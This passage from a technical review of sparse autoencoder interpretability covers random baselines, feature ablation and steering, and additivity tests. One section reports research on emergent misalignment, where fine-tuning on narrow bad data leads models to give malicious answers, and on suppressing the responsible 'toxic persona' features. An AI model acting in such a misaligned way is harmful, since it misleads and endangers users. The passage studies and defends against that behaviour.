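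In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model in which they replaced each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) with a new random vector, so that a word had no consistent representation. Those scores fell close to chance, which shows that the test responds to whether the activations preserve information about the text.

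Random models preserve this information because even random weights give the same token similar activations each time it occurs. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same number of new directions. In simple experiments, random networks with non-linear steps also kept this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "file" in a model that has learned nothing about files.

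The best reply is that random and trained models produce different kinds of features, even when the scores are similar. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argued that random models produce mostly single-token features, which are the easiest to describe and predict. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They also found many single-token features and could not make sense of most of the others.

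Heap and colleagues also have evidence for this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They conclude that the average score is a poor test of whether an SAE has found learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

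Descriptions of the random models' features, such as "the word 'file'", may be accurate, so a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A more useful test would compare trained and random models on features of similar complexity, or at least report how many of the tested features respond to a single token.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. If a dictionary of nearly random directions scores as well as a learned one, the score is poor evidence that the learned directions are the model's own. They used three baselines:

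- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and fixed, while the decoder and the thresholds for activity learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version of a BatchTopK SAE had an average interpretation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, based on a single training run of each. The table gives averages over three runs for other measures. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures how well the features can be used to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

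| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Over three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. Those two scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder does well on probing and poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

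The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because it still has considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. The frozen encoder is a harder test because it fixes in advance which patterns each feature responds to. Only about 30% of its features had interpretation scores above 0.7.

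The results still matter for setting a pass mark. The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is too small to show that full training found better features, and even 30% is a substantial pass rate for random encoder weights. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of SAE.

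Their experiment on artificial data also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them, while BatchTopK recovered only three.

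### False discoveries among many features

Searching a dictionary for features related to a concept can also produce false positives. If none of 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,600 as "sentiment features" by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the expected share of false discoveries.

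A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no information about the label beyond what the original features already contain. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict whether film reviews were positive, giving it both the features and their knockoffs. If βⱼ is the classifier's weight for feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight for its knockoff, the comparison is

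Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

A feature with no information of its own is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance. The method selects the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

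and q is the acceptable share of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 features with the highest average activation in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative values. The 10% limit on false discoveries holds on average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false discoveries.

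Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when a similar feature already supplies the same information. A feature that is irrelevant to sentiment can also be meaningful for something else. The guarantee is also uncertain, because the knockoffs come from a Gaussian approximation, and SAE features aren't Gaussian: they are zero on many inputs and never negative.

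Within those limits, the method is useful for choosing which features to interpret. It tests whether a feature is statistically linked to a label, not whether the feature's description is correct, so the selected features still need the other tests. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one task.

### "Reasoning" features

Descriptions of abstract abilities are the hardest to test, because text that shows such an ability usually also contains characteristic words. Several research groups have identified "reasoning features" by picking the features whose activity differs most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. But reasoning texts also contain more words such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the selected features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

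Sparsity gives a reason to expect features to respond to cue words rather than to reasoning that is spread over many directions. Suppose a reasoning text adds two components of length 1, one along a single "cue" direction and the other spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, at 0.1 each. With λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty shrinks every value by up to 0.25, so the cue keeps 0.75 and the 100 smaller values become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version for random variation and a similar result for TopK.

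One study took the 100 features that best separated two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text significantly increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

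For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples for up to ten rounds. Gemini proposed what a feature might be detecting, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature above half its maximum value on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Of 248 features, none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a mathematics problem.

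This is strong evidence against labeling the tested features "reasoning", but it doesn't show that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be spread over many features, or that a feature may mix it with cues. Their definition is also strict, since a feature qualifies only if a search designed to find counterexamples fails. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as Arabic text, would show how often it rejects correct labels. Token insertion has a similar limit, because it can show that a word is enough to activate a feature but not that the feature responds to nothing else.

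The method is useful for much more than reasoning features. A "deception" or "sycophancy" feature selected by comparing two sets of texts could equally be a detector of typical phrases, and the same two experiments would help reveal whether it is.

### Reporting a partial explanation

A partial explanation should state how much of the activation the tested features supply, how much the untested ones supply, and how large the reconstruction error is. Suppose that in the restaurant example the error makes up 15% of the activation's squared length, about the same as for the fully trained SAE on Gemma. If the error is also perpendicular to the rest, the report would contain these figures:

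| Part of the activation | Share of summed feature values | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Features with tested descriptions | 55% | 23% |
| Features without tested descriptions | 45% | 62% |
| Reconstruction error | Not included | 15% |

The summed values can't include the error, because the error has no feature values. A report that gave only the 55% would leave out the part that the dictionary misses.

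Researchers who can't test every feature can test a sample. If they choose features with probabilities proportional to their average dominance, the pass rate directly estimates the share of activation from features that would pass. The estimate needs an error margin, because if 80 of 100 sampled features pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Coverage can also be poor for one input even when the average over many inputs is good, so an explanation of a single answer should give the figures for that input.

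The report should also give the test, its pass mark, and the pass rate for features from a random model or a partly random SAE. If 80% of the real features and 70% of the random model's features pass, most of the features that pass may be simple token detectors. For the few features the explanation depends on, the researcher should also report precision, sensitivity, and the results of a search for counterexamples.

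How much of the dictionary needs to be interpreted depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a review activated a "disappointment" feature needs a good description of only that feature, even if the rest of the dictionary is unreadable. A researcher who says that disappointment and high prices were the main reasons for a negative label needs evidence that the untested features and the error did not contribute more. That evidence has to come from experiments on the model's output, because shares of activation can show how much remains unexamined but not how much the unexamined part affects that output. The claim that nothing in the activation represents sarcasm requires the most evidence, because the researcher would have to rule out every untested feature and the error. With 45% of the summed values untested, the restaurant example gives almost no support for such a claim.

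## Do the features affect what the model does?

A "disappointment" feature may predict when a model labels a review negative, and editing the feature's value may even change the label. Neither result shows that the unmodified model uses the feature to choose the label, which we would have to show to explain the model's choice.

A feature can accurately predict a property of the text and still have little or no effect on what the model writes. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial languages with known grammars. In a simplified version of English, one SAE feature was active only on adjectives. In a language of arithmetic expressions, another was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. The researchers then held each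 feature at fixed values, from its maximum down to the negative of that maximum, while the model generated text. The share of adjectives hardly changed, and the arithmetic model wrote the required number of expressions (1, 2, 4 or 8) at every setting. Other features may have carried the same information, so the models may not have depended on these two.

### Ablation, steering and the reconstruction error

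In an ablation, the researcher sets a feature's value to zero, or to its average over other inputs, and runs the rest of the model. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, often at every token, including those where the feature was inactive.

Both edits should leave the reconstruction error alone. Write h for the activation, D for the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, c for the decoder's constant offset and r for the reconstruction error. Then

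h = c + Dz + r.

If the researcher changes the code from z to z′ and keeps everything else, the new activation is

h′ = c + Dz′ + r = h + D(z′ − z).

The offset and the error cancel, so the researcher only has to add the change in the decoded features to the original activation. Ablating feature i alone means subtracting zᵢvᵢ from that activation.

Passing only the edited reconstruction, c + Dz′, to the rest of the model removes both the feature and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the feature contributes 0.3 to the score for "negative", the reconstruction error contributes 1.5, and the later layers just add the two. The score then falls by 1.8, six times the feature's own effect.

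Some researchers avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. Both runs then lack the error, but its absence can still distort the result when later layers are non-linear. For example, if the feature contributes 1 and the error contributes 2, a later unit might output the amount by which their total exceeds 2. With the error in place, removing the feature lowers the total from 3 to 2 and the output from 1 to 0. Without the error, removing the feature lowers the total from 1 to 0 and the output stays at 0, so the feature seems irrelevant.

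### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if raising its value produces the behaviour. It is specific if editing it changes this behaviour much more than others, and comparable edits to other features do not have the same result. The change should also be in the expected direction. For example, removing a "disappointment" feature should make negative labels less likely, not more.

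Sufficiency is weak evidence of use, because an edit can work by a route that the model normally leaves idle, as in the earlier three-number example. Steering too strongly can do something similar. Suppose the output is

y = a + max(0, b − 5),

where b is a feature that never exceeds 2 on real text. Steering b to 9 raises the output by 4. On real text b contributes nothing, and ablating it changes nothing. The steering experiment shows only that the model would respond to a value it never produces.

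Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are the activations of two features and both equal 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Removing them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the output comes entirely from them. In a language model, the substitute for a removed feature might be a similar feature, a copy of the information at another token, or a later layer that compensates for the loss. An ablation with no effect shows that the model can produce the same output without the feature, but the model may still use the feature when it is present. To test this, researchers have to remove the likely substitutes as well.

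### What a discovery score can establish

With thousands of features to choose from, researchers usually start with a discovery score, such as the correlation between a feature's value and the model's answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observations of this kind do not in general determine what an edit will do. In one of their examples, two quantities x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and the output equals x₂. The correlation between x₁ and the output is perfect, but changing x₁ alone does nothing. More generally, the observations fit

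y = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

for every value of t, because x₁ − x₂ is always zero in the data. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by t, which could be large, zero or negative. More data of the same kind would not help.

Researchers who have the model's weights can instead use the first-order approximation introduced earlier, which multiplies the planned edit by the gradient (the output's local sensitivity to the activation). Guo and colleagues compared its predictions, averaged over inputs, with the prediction from a regression of the output on the feature's value. They show that the two can differ for three reasons:

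- The response is curved, so the slope across inputs is not the model's local sensitivity.
- Other quantities rise and fall with the feature, and the edit leaves them unchanged.
- The edit is larger on inputs where the model is more sensitive, or less sensitive, than average.

The differences were large in tests on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. Among features chosen for their large regression coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering edit. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features never fire, and its resulting predictions of zero counted as wrong.

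Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all steering edits up to a feature's highest observed value. At five times that value, the prediction was off by more than half the predicted size for most features.

A feature's high rank can be a misleading guide to its effect on the model's output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, and it does not show how common such cases are.

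A discovery score is therefore useful for listing candidate features, and it can show that a feature carries information about the output. It can't give the size or even the sign of an edit's effect. The gradient can give both for small edits, but it doesn't show whether the feature is necessary or sufficient, as Guo and colleagues also point out.

### Interpretability scores and steering

A good description also doesn't reliably mean that a feature can be used to control the model. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a weak rank agreement of 0.30 between the two, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Some of this agreement could come from differences between models or SAE types that affect both scores. When they compared SAEs only within matched groups, the average agreement was 0.25.

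The agreement was weaker among SAEs with more active features per token. The coefficient was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features, 0.18 among those with 160 or 320, and slightly negative above that. Each figure is based on only 15 SAEs, and those for 160 or more active features don't differ clearly from zero. The coefficient also varied by SAE type. It was −0.20 for Gated SAEs and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other four types. An interpretability score may therefore help somewhat in choosing among very sparse SAEs, but help little elsewhere.

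Most features steered badly. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The average score across features was between 0.13 and 0.17.

The proposed remedy is to keep only features that noticeably change the model's next-token probabilities. If p₁ to pₖ are the k highest of these probabilities, the measure is

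C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ)/k.

The researchers amplified one feature at a time and preferred the features that raised or lowered C the most. The table compares the resulting steering scores with those of an earlier selection method, also based on a feature's effect on the output.

| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
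| Earlier output-based selection | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest changes in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These averages imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% over the earlier method. The paper's main figure is 52.52%, perhaps because it averages the percentage improvements of individual SAEs. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may inflate the result. Selecting features clearly helps, but even the best average is only a fifth of the maximum.

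The earlier claim that interpretability and steering are no longer linked among the selected features rests on a coefficient of −0.07. That coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage improvement in steering from selection, not to the steering score after selection. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room to improve, so interpretability could still be linked to steering after selection even with a coefficient near zero.

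### One translation switch among 22 candidates

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requiring a feature to recur across settings is a stricter way to find the features that make a model start translating. The study used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, and four combinations of source, target and instruction language, one of them without any English. To pass, a feature had to be strongly active in more than 60% of the prompts at a chosen position, such as just before the text to translate. Removing it also had to change the activation at the last token in almost the same direction each time. In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings.

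The researchers then doubled or removed each feature on 862 other examples and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. The unedited Gemma 2 scored between 63 and 68. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features controlled translation quality. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The pattern held in all 23 language combinations they later tested. Doubling and removing one Gemma 3 feature also had the expected effects in 22 of the 23 combinations.

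The other features could pass the selection because it tested the direction of a feature's effect on the activation, not its size. A tiny change can have a consistent direction and may still have no effect on the later layers.

The number of features that count as causal depends on the threshold chosen. In Gemma 3, six other features had effects with the expected sign in all eight discovery-setting tests, but those effects were smaller. Large effects can also mislead. Removing one layer-12 feature cut Gemma 3's scores by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the switch did, but doubling that feature also lowered them. The model may need it to produce sensible text at all. An ablation study that only removed features would have ranked this one first.

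Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese text when asked to translate from English to Chinese. It failed 36% of the time without intervention, 22% with the feature doubled and 53% with it removed. In some failures, the model summarised the English text or offered advice about it. The feature seems to affect whether the model translates, which fits the description "starts translating" better than "translates well".

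The study's check for specificity is less convincing. Doubling the feature barely affected how well the model summarised text or recognised names, but the model was so poor at these tasks that harm would have been hard to detect. On Arabic summaries, for example, it scored 0.007 out of 1 before any edit. The study also edited features one at a time, and the remaining 21 may matter in combination.

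### Does a feature have the same effect everywhere?

A feature can affect the output differently in different contexts, though people who read it as a coordinate tend to assume that it pushes the output the same way wherever it is active. Removing the feature always moves the activation along the same line, because its decoder direction is fixed, but the later layers process this change together with the rest of the context.

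Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much it differs. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active and removes the feature in each. It records

Δ = output scores without the feature − output scores with it.

There is one score for every token in the vocabulary, so each Δ is a vector with one entry per token. The method scales these vectors to length one and looks for the simplest shape that fits them, in this order:

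1. One shared direction.
2. One line, with effects pointing both ways along it.
3. Several distinct directions.
4. A space of a few dimensions.
5. An average direction, with variation around it in a few dimensions.

The first shape requires a high average similarity between pairs of effects. If four effects point one way and four the opposite way, 12 of the 28 pairs have similarity 1 and 16 have similarity −1. The average is −0.14 even though all eight effects lie on one line, so the second shape needs its own test. When none of the shapes fits, the method tries looser versions. It labels any remaining cases "diffuse" or leaves them undefined.

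Hoang and colleagues borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like feature concerns fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find value-like features, they searched for features that, when swapped between prompts, change the country Gemma 2 2B assigns to a city. For pointer-like features, they selected those active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The four tasks were copying, looking up a label, applying rules about invented words, and translating, which also draws on fixed knowledge.

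Removing the pointer-like features in groups reduced the model's accuracy. Removing nine of them from a TopK SAE, while keeping the reconstruction error, cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the pointer-like features reduced accuracy more than removing the matched ones, though in one case the gap was under three percentage points.

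The table shows the shapes of the single-feature effects. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task for which it was selected.

| Features | Number tested | Undefined | Diffuse | A few dimensions | Opposite or several directions | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, three SAEs together | 239 | 159 | 74 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
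| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 4,760 | 1,860 | 1,078 | 12 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 441 | 277 | 424 | 11 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 759 | 452 | 530 | 3 | 6 |

Almost no feature of either kind had effects in only a single direction. Effects within a few dimensions were fairly common for value-like features (14% to 36%) but rare for pointer-like features. An explanation such as "this feature pushes the output towards France" is therefore risky unless someone has checked it in several contexts.

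The contrast between pointer-like and value-like features is less well supported. Hoang and colleagues selected the two kinds by different methods, and the pointer-like features are by construction active on nearly every example. Without a comparison to value-like features that are active equally often, we can't tell whether the pointer-like features have diffuse effects because of their operation or because of how often they are active. The effect vectors also come from comparing two reconstructions, both of which leave out the reconstruction error, and this omission may have changed the vectors.

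A diffuse effect can still be consistent. A copying feature that always raises the score of the correct word will raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These are different directions in the space of output scores, but the description "helps to copy" would predict the outcome each time. For such features, the better test is whether the score of the correct answer rises relative to the alternatives.

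### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Research at OpenAI provides one of the more convincing cases of features that affect behaviour. It concerns emergent misalignment: a model that developers fine-tune on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this in GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They narrowed the list in three steps:

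1. They measured how much each feature's average value rose after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept about 1,000 features with large increases.
2. They steered the original model with each of these at a fixed strength (0.4 times the typical size of an activation) and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten with the strongest effect.

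The most powerful of the ten is called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's description, based largely on text that activates it, therefore predicted its effect on the model. That effect was also fairly specific. The feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase factual errors.

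Other results connect the feature to fine-tuning. Steering the original model with the feature made the bad-advice datasets easier to predict, so training on them would tend to strengthen the feature. Its value rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the tests found no misalignment until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

However, the main effects are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured them on the same 44 prompts they used to select the features. Subtracting a direction, unlike ablation, also shifts every token's activation by a fixed amount, even where the feature is inactive, and could counteract misalignment that has another cause. The researchers acknowledge that the setting was favourable, since they already knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could grade it, and only a short fine-tuning run separated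 the models they compared.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to testing whether fine-tuning needs such features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty,

λ × the sum, over the chosen features, of (rise above the original model's value)².

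The penalty is zero unless a feature rises. For features that misalignment had weakened, it applies to falls instead.

They tested the results on prompts not used in the selection. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. When they also froze the layers after the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six domains, while the models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on almost as well as before.

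Penalising random features, or features selected for having changed most without causal screening, had little or only partial success. These controls matter because any penalty might have slowed the training.

With several more rounds of training, however, misalignment gradually came back, even with the later layers frozen. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer while the model wrote its answers removed the misalignment again, so the cause lay at that layer or before it. A new search found other features in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The SAE predates the fine-tuning, so its features may have changed meaning. If they didn't, the 20 features are a main route to misalignment under short training, but longer training can produce misalignment by another route.

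### Controls for a claim of relevance

The table lists controls for the claim that a model labelled a review negative because of its "disappointment" feature. A claim that the feature can steer the model needs only the first five controls.

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Keep the reconstruction error in both the edited and the unedited run | Crediting the feature with what the SAE failed to reconstruct |
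| Make edits of the same size to other features that are active about as often and as strongly | Taking the effect of any disturbance for the effect of this feature |
| Raise and lower the feature in several steps | Taking general damage for a specific role |
| Measure other behaviours that the model performs well enough to get worse at | Overlooking side effects |
| Use new prompts, with new wordings and topics | Picking features that did well by chance, or only in one context |
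| Stay within the values that the feature takes on real text | Opening a route that the model does not normally use |
| Remove the feature from reviews where it is naturally active, and exchange its values between real reviews | Showing that the feature can change the label without showing that it does |
| Remove likely substitutes at the same time | Dismissing a feature because another one takes over |

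The researcher should also report how large the effect is relative to the behavior being explained. Suppose the model scores "negative" 4 points higher than "positive", and removing the feature reduces the gap to 3.5. The feature affects the output, but most of the gap remains, and the model would still choose "negative" without it.

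## Can the effects of single features be added together?

An SAE's decoder adds up its features' contributions, but the features' effects on the model's output may not add up, because the later layers aren't linear. For example, these layers rescale each activation by its overall size, so removing one feature changes the weight of all the others. An explanation that credits several features with separate contributions therefore needs evidence from removing them together, not just one at a time.

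Suppose two features contribute the vectors a and b, and the output is a function y of the activation. If h is the activation with both features removed, their interaction is

y(h + a + b) − y(h + a) − y(h + b) + y(h).

The interaction between two features is the effect of adding both vectors, a and b, minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero if the later layers are linear apart from a constant, even when a and b overlap. If the output y curves smoothly, the interaction is roughly aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of y. Halving both vectors roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter, so the effects of small edits usually add more accurately than those of large ones.

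### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), which *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* introduced in October 2026, measures how far real features depart from additivity. For each prompt, the researchers take the 16 features with the highest values at one token and keep or remove random subsets of them. If S is the set they keep, the new activation is

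h(S) = h − the sum, over the features not in S, of zᵢvᵢ.

The reconstruction error and all other features stay in place, so keeping all 16 gives the original activation h. The researchers then measure an output g(S), such as the score of the correct word minus that of a wrong one, and fit a sum of single effects to it:

a(S) = θ₀ + the sum, over the features in S, of θᵢ.

The residual is the share of the output's variance that the best such sum leaves unexplained:

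SAR₁ = (average of (g(S) − a(S))²) / (variance of g(S)).

A value of 0 means that the effects add perfectly. SAR₂ is the corresponding share after the researchers add a term for every pair of features.

They prove that interactions account for the whole residual. If each feature has an independent 50% chance of staying,

SAR₁ = [1/16 × the sum, over pairs, of (average interaction)² + 1/64 × the sum, over triples, of (average interaction)² + …] / (variance of g(S)),

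where each average runs over the possible subsets of the other features. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sample 384 for each prompt. They fit the sum on 256 of these and test it on the remaining 128.

### A two-feature example

With two features there are only four subsets. The table shows four ways in which the output could depend on features A and B.

| The output depends on | Neither, A, B, both | Average effect of each | Interaction | Variance | SAR₁ |
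|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many are present | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether at least one is present | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.1875 | 1/3 |
| Whether both are present | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.1875 | 1/3 |
| Whether exactly one is present | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second row, the best sum predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. Dividing by the variance of 0.1875 gives 1/3. The theorem gives the same average squared error, (−1)²/16 = 0.0625.

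The second and third rows would both list a contribution of 0.5 for each feature, even though either feature is enough in one case and the model needs both in the other. A list of separate contributions would not show this difference, which appears only in the sign of the interaction.

### How additive are trained features?

The main experiments cover 18 settings, pairing each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with six behaviours, such as copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject. At one fairly late layer per model, the median residual over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Adding the effects of single features therefore explained about 92% to 98% of the variance for a typical prompt.

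Additivity was worse in earlier layers. For three behaviours in each model, the median residual at the earliest layer tested was between 0.11 and 0.28, and it fell towards the last layer in eight of the nine cases. Additivity was also worse for longer lists of features. For number comparisons in Gemma 3 1B, the residual rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with twenty. When the researchers subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as one would expect from the second-derivative argument.

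In a comparison of six SAEs for the same layer, an SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt barely predicted whether feature effects could be added together. Across three behaviours, its correlation with how often the sum of effects got the direction of a change wrong was −0.11 to −0.01, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for SAR₁.

The results of single-feature ablations can fail to add up even when the residual is low. Each fitted θᵢ averages a feature's effect over many subsets, while an ablation study usually removes one feature from the full activation. Suppose the output is the square of the number of features kept, out of 16. SAR₁ is then only 0.028, and the fitted effects are 16 each, which correctly add up to the total of 256. But removing one feature from the full set lowers the output from 256 to 225, a drop of 31. Sixteen such drops add up to 496, almost twice the true total. Researchers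 who want to add up contributions should therefore fit them over many subsets, or at least check the sum by removing all the listed features at once.

The residual also describes only one prompt at a time, so adding feature effects may work for one review but not for another. Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect varies between contexts, and Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective can switch off many of a noun's features.

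### The rotation control

Low residuals could simply reflect later layers that are nearly linear, in which case any coordinates would do well. To test this, the researchers divided the same total contribution into 16 different vectors by a random rotation. For three features that contribute d₁, d₂ and d₃, one such rotation gives

(−d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃)/3, (2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3 and (2d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃)/3.

These vectors have the same sum as the originals and span the same space. The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated vectors in all 18 settings, though the gap varied widely. The table shows five of these settings.

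| Model and behaviour | Learned features | Rotated vectors | Prompts on which the learned features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, number comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma, naming the recipient of a gift | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, number comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

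Both columns use the same space and the same later layers, so the control shows that the choice of coordinates matters. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and another trained dictionary might do as well or better, so the result doesn't establish that the learned features are the model's own variables.

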